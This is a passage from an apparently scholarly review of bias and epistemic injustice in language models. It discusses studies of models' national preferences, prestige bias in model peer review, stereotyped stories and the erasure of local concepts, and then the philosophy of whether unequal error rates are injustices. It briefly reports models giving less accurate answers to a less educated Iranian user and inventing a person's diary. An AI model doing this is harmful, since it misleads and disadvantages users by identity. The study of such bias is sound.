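The three large models strongly favoured requesters from poorer countries, the opposite of what Ibrahim and colleagues found in people. They chose requesters from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda in nearly every comparison and usually passed over those from Qatar and Kuwait. At equal income, Claude's preference disappeared and GPT-4o's reversed. Relatively few pairs had similar incomes, though, so the figures in the last column are less certain.

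The two small models favoured the Global North even at equal income. Unlike the larger ones, they can run on a laptop or phone, so they are likely candidates for a private email assistant. But their choices also depended heavily on the order of the names. Llama chose the first person named in 95% of cases when that person was the northern applicant and in 55% when it was the southern one. Averaging the two orders removes most of this effect, though a real user would see the result of only one order.

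Real differences in prominence can't explain any of these preferences, because the requests gave no information about anyone's work. The large models' preference could be seen as a bias or as a sensible way to break a tie. A professor who could help only one student might reasonably choose the one whose university can't afford the journal. Claude refused to choose in 8.2% of the dataset requests, usually saying that choosing by nationality would be discriminatory.

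Favouring a researcher because she needs help is also different from treating her as good at research. In *Everybody Hates Chris*, the teacher gave Chris extra help because she had a low opinion of him. When the models explained choosing people from the Global South, they often used words such as "need" and "limited". For people from the Global North, they more often used "reputation", "rigorous" and "expertise". The models wrote these explanations after choosing. Part of the contrast comes from different models using different words, but AlDahoul and colleagues found a similar pattern within Claude alone. A model could therefore send an Ethiopian researcher every article she asks for and still rank her work below a Swede's.

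### Judging identical manuscripts

Some peer reviewers already use language models. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, cite an estimate that models may have substantially modified up to 17% of the sentences in reviews at leading computer science conferences. To test whether an author's identity affects a model's reviews, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, act as both editor and reviewer for ten published papers.

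The researchers attributed each paper in turn to 40 invented people at four real universities: Harvard, Stanford, and two much less prestigious universities in the same states, Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus. The model judged every combination 50 times, so any consistent difference between its judgments of the same paper had to come from the name or the university.

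When the university was less prestigious, the editor's quality score was about 1.0% lower and the reviewer's about 0.6% lower. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of these papers, compared with an average of 6.7%. This effect only just reached statistical significance, and prestige had no significant effect on whether the editor rejected a paper without review. The drop in the editor's scores is better supported, because it appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

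Gender and race made little difference on average, at most 0.3% on any outcome. But being a woman was a greater disadvantage at the less prestigious universities, where women's rejection rate relative to men's was 1.6 points higher than at Harvard and Stanford. Checking each characteristic separately would have missed most of this difference, as with the less educated Iranian users in the earlier test of Claude.

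Unexpectedly, naming the author and university reduced rejections by 1.7 points compared with anonymous papers, and even less prestigious universities seem to have benefited somewhat. However, this estimate is fairly uncertain because there were only 500 anonymous reviews at this stage, compared with 80,000 named ones.

These effects are small, but the test may understate them. All ten papers had already appeared in *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, so few were close to rejection, and a slightly lower score would matter more for a borderline paper. Howell and colleagues tested only one model, but they cite two other audits that also found higher ratings for authors at elite institutions. One audit covered economics papers, and the other tested nine models on machine-learning papers. All four universities in Howell and colleagues' test were American, so we can't tell from it how the model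 would treat a paper from Lagos or La Paz.

The versions of each paper were identical, so merit can't explain the lower scores. But human reviewers also favour prestigious universities, and the experiment didn't have people judge the same ten papers, so it can't show whether using a model would make peer review more or less biased.

A second experiment is more informative about amplification. Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same invented people. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women. Among full-time teaching staff in the United States, 53.7% of men and 40.8% of women have tenure. The gap in the CVs was therefore nearly double the real one, 23.5 points compared with 13, although the comparison is rough because the invented academics came from only four universities. The model also gave tenure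 far more often to people at Harvard and Stanford, whereas tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

An editor could remove names and universities before giving a paper to a model, but the model might still recognise well-known work. Before Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts of the ten papers, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who had written six of them. The journal published the papers after the model's training data ended, but earlier drafts or press coverage of those six were already online. A model is more likely to recognise work that has circulated in this way, so even anonymous review could favour authors who are already prominent.

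## Can a model convey ideas that its main sources lack?

A model can get every name and fact right and still describe people's lives in someone else's concepts. Suppose a student in Ghana asks a chatbot, in English, what part an uncle plays in a child's life. It answers, correctly, that an uncle is the brother of a child's mother or father, that many uncles act as mentors, and that some help with school fees.

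But among the Akan, Ghana's largest group of peoples, a child traditionally belongs to the mother's lineage, as does the mother's brother, the *wɔfa*. By custom he has authority over his sister's children, and they may inherit from him. The father's brother belongs to a different lineage and has no such role. The English word "uncle" covers both men, so the answer replaces the *wɔfa* with a kindly relative with no particular duties. A fact-checker would find no errors in the answer, and a reader who knew only English kinship wouldn't notice that anything was missing.

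English can express the idea. "Mother's brother" identifies the right man, and two more sentences could explain his role. But most English writing about uncles doesn't need that explanation, so a model trained on it is unlikely to add it unless someone asks.

Sometimes a missing concept causes an obvious error. Hungarian speakers normally use different words for an elder brother (*báty*) and a younger one (*öcs*). A program that translates "my brother is three years younger than me" with *báty* produces a sentence about an elder brother who is younger than the speaker. A Hungarian reader would notice this at once, but the student in Ghana has no such obvious error to alert them.

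### Bias in the design of language technology

Paula Helm and her co-authors call this kind of problem language modelling bias. As Khanna and Li summarise their argument, language technology inherently favours certain languages. It is precise in the languages of dominant groups but less able to represent concepts that matter to marginalised communities.

The clearest cases involve multilingual dictionaries built for computers. If such a dictionary files every word under an English meaning, the Swahili words *mchele* (uncooked rice) and *wali* (cooked rice) both end up under "rice", and any program that relies on it will treat them as interchangeable. Collecting more Swahili text won't help, because the dictionary has nowhere to record the difference. Bella, Helm and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity*, also blame research methods that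 disregard what language communities need.

This argument fits dictionaries better than LLMs, which have no fixed list of English meanings and can learn from Swahili text that people cook *mchele* and eat *wali*. Bella and colleagues define the bias as uneven performance between languages under similar test conditions. This definition makes the bias measurable, but a test can satisfy it without addressing the original complaint. If researchers translate an English test into Swahili, a model could score equally well in both languages without having to tell *mchele* from *wali*.

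In the uncle example, a local idea drops out of the answer, but a model can also leave speakers of a language without access to a widely shared idea. Khanna and Li give the example of isiZulu training text that contains no words for dinosaurs or evolution, which would make it hard for a model to discuss biology in isiZulu.

### Epistemicide and erasure

Some critics think such substitutions could eventually destroy whole ways of knowing. The sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos uses the word "epistemicide" for making other ways of knowing impossible. Mollema argues that LLMs could automate this process and calls the result "generative hermeneutical erasure."

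1. People can question some things only because they hold others certain. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein compared these certainties to hinges, which must stay put if the door is to turn. Someone who seriously doubted that she had two hands would no longer know what counted as evidence for anything.
2. Concepts can work as hinges too. Mollema takes this from the philosopher Camila Lobo, who argues that without a firm concept of sexual harassment, women could not say with conviction what was wrong. Lobo calls this epistemic silence.
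3. Some communities have hinges that others lack. Akan thought explains a person partly through the *okra*, which gives life to the body, and the *sunsum*, an activating principle. It also refers to *mogya*, the blood that makes people social beings, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father.
4. LLMs answer by default from the concepts that dominate their training text, which are mostly Western, and they do so in a neutral voice that seems to come from no particular place.
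5. As people come to rely on LLMs for teaching and information, local concepts stop working as certainties and fall out of use, which leaves a new silence.

Mollema thinks colonial rule created the conditions for this erasure by imposing foreign languages and concepts. He calls that background "epistemic colonisation", but uses "colonisation" partly as a metaphor, since AI companies need not intend to dominate anyone. Kay and colleagues use "hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where a model misrepresents a group. Erasure goes further because it would also change how the group's members think.

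The first three steps are fairly plausible, although Berenstain's account of Carmita Wood suggests that people can understand a wrong quite well before it has an agreed name. The evidence for the fourth is thin. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, including "What gives life to the body?" and "How does fatherhood shape children?", and reports that the answers didn't mention the Akan concepts. But the questions were in English and didn't mention Ghana, and a Ghanaian student who asked the first one while revising for a biology exam would want to read about oxygen. Mollema accepts that a model shouldn't answer in Akan terms by default, and that it can define those terms, so it is hard to say what a better answer would have been.

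He also cites better evidence, a study by Atari and colleagues in which people and ChatGPT chose which two of three words belong together. ChatGPT tended to choose by category, as people in rich Western countries do. With "bread", "lettuce" and "oven", that means pairing bread with lettuce because both are foods, while people in many other countries would pair bread with the oven that bakes it. A third example doesn't fit his theory. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refused to tell reporters who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei was, which looks like ordinary censorship and has nothing to do with how rare a concept is in the training text.

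Mollema has no evidence for the fifth step, which predicts how people will think after years of using chatbots. Akan families have passed on the idea of the *okra* for generations even though biology textbooks omit it. A chatbot that also omits it might do no more damage than the textbooks, unless it replaces conversations people used to have with their relatives.

Mollema does answer one objection, that dominant and marginalised groups share a great deal of knowledge, such as that a fuel gauge reading "E" means the tank needs filling. He replies that models preserve this shared knowledge because it is so common in their training text, but suppress rare ideas that have no Western counterpart. This clarifies what people might lose, but it gives no further reason to think they will lose it.

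### Stories about people from other countries

Fiction shows a model's defaults well because the model has to supply whatever the prompt leaves out. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500,000 very short stories from five models of the GPT-4 generation. Half the prompts put an American in a position of power over another character, such as a doctor treating a patient or a star student mentoring a struggling one. In these stories, characters given another nationality were 61.5 times as likely to have the less powerful role as the more powerful one.

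This figure sounds worse than it is, because the prompts had already made the powerful character American, so the other character was almost the only one who could be foreign. The roles the models gave each nationality are more informative.

| Countries | Most common role | Share of these countries' characters |
|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee with an American software developer as mentor | 59.3% |
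| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Patient of an American doctor | 57.5% |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, Vietnam | Patient of an American nurse | 50.5% |
| 14 countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Canada, France and Japan | Friend who learns a life skill from an American | 19.5% |

Characters from France or Brazil appeared in many kinds of scenes, usually as friends or romantic partners, while characters from Kenya or Guatemala were usually ill. In one story, a boy who has just moved from Mexico struggles in his Spanish class until an American classmate helps him.

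Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether models simply favour whichever country the prompt names. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small, newer model, write 1,500 stories for each of 195 countries, with the powerful character coming from that country. Only 172 of the 292,500 stories gave the other character a different nationality. Of these, 21 were about Americans (1.4% of the American stories), and no other country had more than six. The foreigner in need of rescue therefore seems to appear most often in stories about Americans.

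They also conclude that changing the model made little difference, because the rate in the older models' stories was 1.8%. But that figure includes the half of the stories whose prompts gave nobody any power. Without those stories, the rate is about 3.6%, so the newer model may well have improved.

Finally, they looked for phrases that distinguished stories about the Global Majority, which they define as the 135 members of a United Nations bloc of developing countries. These included "mango tree", "bustling market" and "eyes sparkling". Stories about other countries were more likely to include "final exam" and "coffee breaks". These phrases are not objectionable in themselves, and a phrase can be distinctive without being common. But if stories about Kabul tend to be about markets, and exams appear mostly in stories about places like Toronto, readers will learn little about exams in Kabul.

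### Four chatbots on African development

In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) tested current chatbots on a much smaller scale. Between September 2025 and February 2026, they gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot four questions about development and two story openings with 12 names that suggest different South African communities, for 112 runs in all.

Characters with Black African names often lived in townships and hoped to escape hardship, while Afrikaner men had plans. In ChatGPT's story, Mthokozisi Sithole carries a notebook of goals that sometimes feel "impossibly big". Schalk has a timetable that ends with him joining the engineering society. Some of these contrasts could be due to chance, because there was only one story for each combination of name, opening and chatbot. McKenna and Tshuma call the study exploratory.

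It is also unclear what kind of story would have satisfied them. They object that models define African characters by family sacrifice and communal duty, which they say reflects a Western individualist view of African life. But if the model had given Mthokozisi Schalk's timetable, a critic could have complained that it had turned him into a Western individualist. To test the claim, researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as a good portrayal, preferably with readers from the communities concerned.

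The development questions come closer to testing concepts. All four chatbots called the terms problematic in a sentence or two, then described poor countries by income, infrastructure, literacy and life expectancy. None explained Walter Rodney's theory that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment, or mentioned Samir Amin, Frantz Fanon or Achille Mbembe. Only one of the 16 answers mentioned *Dead Aid*, a book against aid by the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo. McKenna and Tshuma call this absence epistemicide, by which they mean systematically failing to recognise a body of knowledge as knowledge.

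The missing names are weak evidence, since a short answer to "What do developing countries need?" may not name any theorists. The missing theory is more serious, because what anyone should do about poverty depends partly on whether poor countries are behind on a common path or rich countries made them poor. A student who read only these answers would hardly know that scholars disagree about this. Still, "epistemicide" is a very strong word for leaving something out of an answer, especially since McKenna and Tshuma accept that models can write about African thinkers when asked.

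### Default answers and what a model can do on request

If models can explain minority ideas on request, the problem may be their default answers rather than missing information. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) measures the difference between what ten models produce by default and the information they contain, though for famous people and mathematical proofs rather than local concepts. Each prompt, such as a request for a story about a well-known chemist, had many right answers.

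When asked the same thing ten times, the models averaged between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. Together, the ten models named only 2% to 24% of the people on Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, models often gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 others.

The researchers then asked for alternatives. With ten responses in each case, every model produced more valid names than before. The median gain across prompts was over 80 names when they kept asking for another person, and 51 when they asked for several people at once. In the most extreme case, ordinary requests had produced only about 1% of what persistent questioning could get from a model.

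So a narrow answer is poor evidence that a model knows nothing else. But asking for more doesn't always work. In 22% of the rounds of repeated questioning, the model failed to add a new valid name, usually because it repeated an old one. Of the names that one older model, Qwen 2.5, gave, 71% were invalid. A model that has seen only a few documents about a local concept might likewise invent an explanation when asked for more.

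People also have to know what to ask for. An Akan student who grew up with a *wɔfa* can ask about him by name. A teacher in London or a child of Ghanaian parents who has never heard the word can't, so the default answer is often the only one they will see.

None of these studies tested whether models can explain local concepts well. Researchers could test this by asking people who use a concept to write questions about it and judge the answers. Some questions would name the concept, and others would only describe a situation where it matters. If models did well only when the question named the concept, that would show they can explain it but don't bring it up by default.

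### Fewer misunderstandings

If the student had discussed uncles with a friend from another country, one of them would probably have said something that made no sense to the other. Ramsoomair, in *Pressing Matters*, thinks chatbots reduce this kind of friction. She argues that people whose experience fits the dominant concepts badly are especially likely to notice gaps in those concepts, because they have to deal with both. A chatbot tends to assume the most likely meaning of an unclear remark and carry on, so the user may never learn that there was another meaning.

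Ramsoomair considers the objection that a machine's mistakes can cause friction too. Facebook once translated a Palestinian's "good morning" as "hurt them", and a failure that blatant gets attention. She also allows that chatbots' bland style may only reflect immature technology. She replies that even a chatbot that captured each person's voice would leave people with fewer conversations of their own, and so fewer chances to misunderstand each other and sort it out.

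This is plausible if chatbots replace conversations, but Ramsoomair doesn't measure whether they do. Chatbots can also create friction. Their replies can include clarifying questions, and a student too shy to argue with her teacher can ask a chatbot for the best case against her own view.

### Disagreement within communities

Including the Akan view in a model's answer would first require deciding what that view is. The Ghanaian philosophers Kwame Gyekye and Kwasi Wiredu disagreed about the *okra*. Gyekye thought it was an immaterial soul, while Wiredu thought it was partly physical and that "soul" was a misleading translation. An answer that calls the *okra* a soul might replace an Akan concept with a Christian one, or it might reflect Gyekye's interpretation.

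The same is true of African thought about development. Amin, an Egyptian Marxist, wanted poor countries to stop shaping their economies around the world market, whereas Moyo wants more trade and private investment in place of aid. Presenting either view as the African perspective would be misleading.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe a general form of this problem, in which a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. Their examples include "fatwa engines" and "digital rabbis", religious chatbots that can reduce a long tradition of argument to a single ruling. A human scholar must also choose an interpretation, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that people know who the scholar is and can turn to a rival. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate how often models do this.

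"Western" and "non-Western" are even coarser categories. Hungarian is a European language, but unlike English it has separate words for elder and younger brothers. In the stories that Nguyen and colleagues studied, Russians and Ukrainians had the same typical role as Indians and Pakistanis, while Brazilians appeared alongside the French. Atari and colleagues found that GPT's answers to questions about values and attitudes were closest to those of people in a group of countries that included the United States, Australia, Germany and Andorra. Mollema himself suspects that the models' slant is more American than Western. If so, a user in Lisbon or Athens may also get answers based on American assumptions, though she probably has more books in her own language to check them against.

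## Is an unequal error rate an injustice or only an error?

A user in Athens who gets answers built on American assumptions is worse off than an American user. The third step of the argument makes a stronger claim, that such failures wrong people as knowers. *Equity Bias* (2026) asserts that AI systems commit testimonial injustice when models trained on data from dominant groups "systematically diminish marginalised voices". But the same paper follows Fricker in defining testimonial injustice by the listener's prejudice. This invites an objection:

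1. Testimonial injustice requires a hearer who gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice.
2. A language model is not a hearer and has no prejudices.
3. So a model's unequal errors are at most bad luck or poor engineering.

Fricker's text gives the objection some support. She does not count innocent mistakes, or even careless ones, as injustices. McGlynn, in *Epistemic Injustice: Phenomena and Theories*, discusses another of her examples, a truthful man whose audience takes him for a liar because he avoids eye contact and keeps pausing. Fricker attributes this to bad luck, since such behaviour often is a sign of lying and the audience has no prejudice against him. A model that gets a village's history wrong because most documents get it wrong seems to be in the same position as that audience.

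But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises show at most that a model's errors are not testimonial injustices in Fricker's sense. On her account, hermeneutical injustice has no perpetrator. She also accepts that power can operate without anyone exercising it, as when members of some group tend not to vote though nobody in particular excludes them. She even calls her exclusion of innocent error "largely a terminological point". To show that an unequal error rate is only an error, one would also have to show that it isn't another kind of injustice.

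### Could a model be a prejudiced hearer?

The second premise is also less secure than it looks. A model takes the hearer's place when it screens an asylum application or responds to what users tell it about themselves. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, argue that a system believes something if, roughly, it is disposed to reason and act as though it were true. They add that little would change if one spoke only of "belief-like states". By this standard, a model that consistently rates members of some group as less honest has something close to a prejudiced belief. It would still lack the emotional investment that Fricker thinks makes a prejudice culpable, or at least its errors can be explained without assuming one.

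Ma and Valton disagree with each other about whether such a state can wrong anyone by itself. COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, gave a score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies. One author finds it very intuitive that the score itself wronged Borden, but the other doesn't if nobody had acted on the score or told her about it. The disagreement matters less for chatbots, because someone usually reads their output.

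Crawford argues in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* that a hearer who discounts a speaker out of prejudice wrongs her because he cannot justify his response to her. This explanation seems to require a hearer who owes the speaker a justification. A model can generate text that reads like a justification, but the people who can answer for its behaviour work for the company that built or deployed it.

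### Injustice without ill will

One reply to the objection is that an institution can treat people unjustly even if nobody in it means to. Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, argues that individual virtue matters but that we also need to ask what justice requires of the systems that gather and assess testimony. As Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"*, explains, she distinguishes transactional injustice, which happens in dealings between individuals, from structural injustice. She describes three ways in which people who are individually blameless can discredit a group:

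- **Unequal access to markers of credibility.** People judge strangers by signs such as education. The signs may be fairly reliable, but a group with bad schools will have fewer of them.
- **Ethnocentrism.** People tend to trust their own group more. This is often harmless, but it does damage in a segregated society where one group runs most institutions.
- **Shared reality bias.** People who spend time together come to see the world alike, and may not notice that others see it differently.

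Each of these has a rough counterpart in how developers build models. A quality filter relies on markers of good writing, raters may prefer the kind of answer they are used to, and web pages copied from one another look like agreement. Anderson wasn't writing about AI, but a crawler, a filter and a panel of raters together form a system for gathering and assessing testimony. In a talk abstract included in the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker has since described testimonial injustice as having expanded from a purely transactional idea to one that includes Anderson's structural kind. So the objection's first premise is true only of transactional injustice.

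Miragoli uses a loose notion of prejudice, based less on people's attitudes than on flaws in the information around them. Fabian Schuppert argues in *Understanding Social Struggles* (2026), a collection he edited with Hilkje Hänel, that chatbots produce epistemic injustices "by design" and not through malfunction. This seems too strong. Gaps in reliability are a predictable result of how developers train models, but some have shrunk a lot as models improved, which would be odd if the design required them.

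The structural reply answers the objection, but it doesn't establish which disparities are unjust. Models also give little credibility to people who think the Earth is flat, and that isn't an injustice. Christman raises a related problem about hermeneutical injustice. When people complain that society doesn't understand them, we can't assume that it has excluded them unjustly, because some complaints are special pleading.

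### Unfair shares of knowledge

The philosopher David Coady offers a second reply, which doesn't depend on how anyone judges a speaker. He defines distributive epistemic injustice as "injustice in the distribution of the epistemic good of knowledge" (quoted in Concept Cartography, *distributive epistemic injustice*). In 2007 Fricker set such cases aside because she saw nothing distinctively epistemic in them. McGlynn reports that she later conceded the point, and her 2013 paper *Epistemic justice as a condition of political freedom?* accepts both a distributive and a discriminatory form. Coady then challenged the distinction between the two in *Epistemic injustice as distributive injustice*.

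*Where's the Harm in It?* objects that once we treat knowledge as a good, sharing it fairly raises the same question as sharing any other property, so the injustice isn't distinctly epistemic. That may be right, but it is a reason not to call the unequal error rate "epistemic", rather than a reason not to call it an injustice. A mother who gets wrong medical advice because of the language she speaks would have little reason to care whether her complaint is classified as epistemic.

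A fair share of knowledge is harder to define. *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice* proposes looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do, including getting knowledge from common pools. Suppose a chatbot makes 10% more errors in Danish and in Khmer than in English. A Dane who reads English and has a doctor nearby can still find out what she needs to know. A Khmer speaker who can't read English and has no doctor nearby may not be able to, so the same gap is worse for her.

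The discriminatory form can also lead to the distributive one. Bai argues in *Epistemic Injustice and Scientific Knowledge Distribution* that discrimination in how scientific knowledge is distributed eventually produces unequal access to it. In the invented hill village, the colonial officer may have ignored the villagers' account because he thought them unreliable. If so, he was a prejudiced hearer in Fricker's sense, and the model's mistake a century later is a consequence of his injustice, even if neither the model nor its developers are prejudiced. Such a history would be hard to prove for most real gaps, since low incomes and poor internet access also leave communities with little text online.

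### Developers who know about a gap

The third reply is that the wrong lies with the people who build and deploy models. Developers often know about the faults of generative AI, even though Kay and colleagues call the technology an "unwitting perpetrator". Kay and both colleagues listed Google DeepMind or Google Research as an affiliation when they described access injustice between languages in 2024. This doesn't show what Google's managers knew or did, but it would be hard for Google to claim that nobody there had thought of the problem.

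An example from the philosopher Ishani Maitra, which McGlynn discusses, helps explain why knowing matters. A police officer dismisses a woman's report of rape only because she seems shifty, and doesn't try to check it. Maitra thinks he wrongs her even if shifty people usually are lying. McGlynn considers the reply that the officer has simply failed at his job, but suspects that someone with no professional duty would also harm her by dismissing her this way. On either view, relying on a usually accurate sign is a poor excuse when the stakes are high and checking is easy. A company that promotes its chatbot for health questions is in a similar position if it never tests the answers in languages it claims to support.

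One could answer that this is negligence and that Fricker doesn't count carelessness as testimonial injustice, but her example was a single careless web search. A company that repairs faults for rich customers and leaves the same faults for poor ones, year after year, has made a choice. If it made that choice purely for revenue, without a low opinion of the people it neglects, they have suffered unfairness but not the insult Fricker describes. The third reply therefore identifies who should answer for a gap, but it needs Anderson's or Coady's account to explain why the gap is unjust. The reply is also hard for outsiders to apply, because companies seldom publish what they knew about a fault and when they knew it.

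### Fame, equal coverage and stretched terms

Even if injustice doesn't require prejudice, there can be good reasons for unequal treatment. If someone asks for the most influential physicists, citations are fair evidence. Schuppert objects that being well linked is not a good enough reason to treat a source as an authority, partly because money can buy visibility. He is right about web search, but his account fits a model's parametric memory and tuning much less well. His evidence is an informal three-month trial of three chatbots.

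*Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018), by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, argues that matching credibility to the evidence, as Fricker recommends, doesn't rule out every testimonial injustice. Following fair evidence can still deprive someone of credit. Suppose a model has fair evidence that each of many quotations has a 75% chance of being by a famous author and a 25% chance of being by an obscure one. If the model always names the famous author, it will be right 75% of the time. If it names each author in proportion to the odds, it will be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). So the more accurate policy never credits the obscure author, who wrote a quarter of the quotations. The problem comes from giving only one name. An answer that named both authors and gave the odds would match the evidence better.

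Another objection is that nobody is owed equal coverage. The residents of a hamlet of 40 people can't expect a chatbot to provide as much information about it as about Paris. A developer could also equalise error rates by making the model worse on Paris, which would help no one. It therefore makes more sense to compare what people get with what they could reasonably expect than to compare it only with what others get.

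Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) take a similar approach in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, defining a deficit as Δ = |I* − I|, where I* is the ideal condition and I the actual one. For testimony, I* is how reliable a speaker is and I is how much credibility she gets. A speaker who deserves 0.8 and gets 0.5 has a deficit of 0.3, but so does one who deserves 0.5 and gets 0.8, because the formula takes the absolute difference. The measure also can't show whether a deficit is unjust. Quaresmini and colleagues count a deficit as an injustice when it is systematic and structured by prejudice, which brings back the original objection, and they explicitly leave open what makes it wrongful.

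The last worry is that a term covering every disparity explains nothing. Their tables list 12 kinds of epistemic injustice. Mollema's examples range from underpaid data labelling to someone who refuses to believe that her housemate has done the dishes. The philosopher Kristie Dotson's related idea of epistemic violence requires neither prejudice nor fault. As McGlynn recounts, Dotson applies it to a three-year-old who doesn't understand a warning about fire and burns someone's property. Many people will find it strange to call this violence. The example suggests that an account without a prejudiced hearer needs some other condition to exclude ordinary accidents.

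### A test with four conditions

A narrower test could treat an unequal error rate as an epistemic injustice only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The gap follows social identity or power.
2. Someone could avoid it at reasonable cost.
3. It affects people as givers or seekers of knowledge.
4. They can't readily contest it, meaning that their objections have little chance of changing the answers.

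The first condition replaces prejudice as the link between the error and a person's other disadvantages. The second excludes bad luck, and the third excludes wrongs that have little to do with knowledge, such as charging some customers more.

The fourth condition draws on *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, in which Fricker argues that police forces, juries and complaints panels need testimonial justice too. Groups that these institutions don't hear can't contest wrongful treatment, and so lack political freedom. A formal procedure isn't enough. Tom Robinson had a lawyer and a trial, but the jury's prejudice meant that nothing he said could help him. This condition is the most debatable of the four, because a quick correction doesn't undo the harm a wrong answer has already done. One could reasonably treat it instead as a measure of how serious the injustice is.

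Based on her 2007 account, Fricker would reject the whole test, because the test doesn't require anything bad in a hearer's judgement. Dotson might find the test too strict, because people can be harmed by ignorance that nobody could easily have avoided.

| Case | Follows identity or power? | Avoidable at reasonable cost? | Giver or seeker? | Hard to contest? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
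| Error about a rare fact | Sometimes | Often not, but inventing an answer is | Either | Usually | Usually only an error |
| Author left out though named in the source | Yes | Yes | Giver | Yes | Injustice |
| Worse answer to a less educated user | Yes, where it happens | Yes | Seeker | Yes | Injustice, where it happens |
| Unsupported language | Usually | Depends on the language | Mainly seeker | Yes | Disputed |

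Every community has rare facts, and a model that fails to recall them equally often for every community treats nobody unjustly. The invented diary of Setsuko S. is harder to classify, because inventing it was avoidable, as DeepSeek's abstention shows, and it affected her as a giver of knowledge. But a chatbot might just as easily have invented a diary for an English girl whose family had also kept hers offline. Setsuko's case starts to look like an injustice, rather than only an error, if chatbots do this more often to people whose countries have less English text online. We can't establish whether they do from a single question to three chatbots.

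The omission of authors is the clearest case of an unequal error rate that is also an injustice. Llama 4 Maverick left out Black women more often than White men, even when it was given the author's name. GPT-5.1 had almost no such gap, so a developer can avoid it. If Llama had left out Black women only as often as White men, about two in five of the omissions of Black women wouldn't have happened. No individual author can tell whether hers was one of them, so the injustice lies in the pattern more than in any single answer. Fricker allows for this kind of cumulative wrong in her example of the flattered member of the elite. But she might still deny that this is testimonial injustice, because a reader who never sees an author's name hasn't disbelieved that author.

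The case of the less educated user comes closest to Fricker's original idea, because the model responds to who the user is. When Claude 3 Opus answered a question correctly for other users but not for a less educated Iranian, the error did not come from missing information, and she would have had no way of seeing the better answer. The dispute here is mostly about facts, since the biographies were invented, the model is old and newer tests find smaller effects. If a user gets less information because she asked for short answers, the gap may not depend on identity at all. The test also misses wrongs that don't affect accuracy. When a model gave Alexei, the invented Russian villager, a correct answer in broken English, his error rate didn't rise, but he had good reason to feel insulted as a knower.

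People will disagree most about unsupported languages. On Coady's account, the lack of support can be an epistemic injustice, whereas on Fricker's 2007 account it would be an ordinary question of fair distribution. A company that openly says it doesn't support a language also seems less blameworthy than one that advertises support and gives unreliable answers. Much then depends on what cost is reasonable. Suppose it costs $50,000 to build a decent test of medical answers in a new language. For a language with 10 million speakers, that is half a cent per person, and a large company would find it hard to justify refusing. For one with 2,000 speakers, it is $25 per person, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether the company, a government or nobody should pay.

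## Does wide use entrench existing hierarchies or loosen them?

Even if nobody pays to support a small language, answers in it may improve as models get better. They may also get worse if reliance on models changes what people read and write. The fourth step of the argument predicts that they will get worse, with scale and feedback making uneven answers so hard to correct that models act as gatekeepers. Defenders of chatbots reply that many people in poor countries now have better access to knowledge than ever before. Both claims could be true, since someone can learn a lot from a model while her community's account of itself becomes harder to find.

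### Four feedback routes

Suppose that chatbots repeat the market story about the invented hill village, and that only one page, by the village association, mentions the flood. The market story could become more entrenched in four ways:

1. Travel sites publish the chatbot's answer, developers collect those pages, and the next model trains on more copies of it.
2. Students who already have an answer don't visit the association's page. With no readers, the association stops adding to it.
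3. Local authors draft articles with a chatbot, or imitate the pages that chatbots cite, and their work drifts towards the usual account.
4. A historian asks a chatbot for sources and misses the one study that recorded the villagers' memories. She doesn't cite it, so it looks less important to the next historian.

Losing the association's page may matter more than gaining another copy of the market story, because in Pan and colleagues' test, whether models mentioned a disagreement depended mainly on how much support the rarer answer had.

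### A toy model

Suppose that 20% of the text about an event gives a minority account and 80% gives the majority account, and that a model repeats each account in proportion to the square of its share. Odds of 4 to 1 then become 16 to 1, and only 5.9% of the model's text gives the minority account. Suppose also that models write 30% of the new text, people write the rest, and the next model learns from this new text.

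What happens next depends on where people get their accounts. If they take them from the latest corpus, their writing mirrors it. If they write from what they know independently, 20% of their text always gives the minority account.

| Source of people's writing | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest corpus | 15.8% | 12.1% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Half from each | 15.8% | 13.5% | 12.5% | About 11.5% |
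| Independent knowledge | 15.8% | 15.0% | 14.9% | About 15% |

The decline starts because the model repeats the common account more often than its share. If it repeated accounts in exact proportion, the minority share would stay at 20% in every row. Whether the decline stops depends on how much people write independently. Even if only half of what they write is independent, the minority account survives at a lower level. The first round is identical in all three cases, so a researcher who measured the share after one round couldn't tell which outcome to expect.

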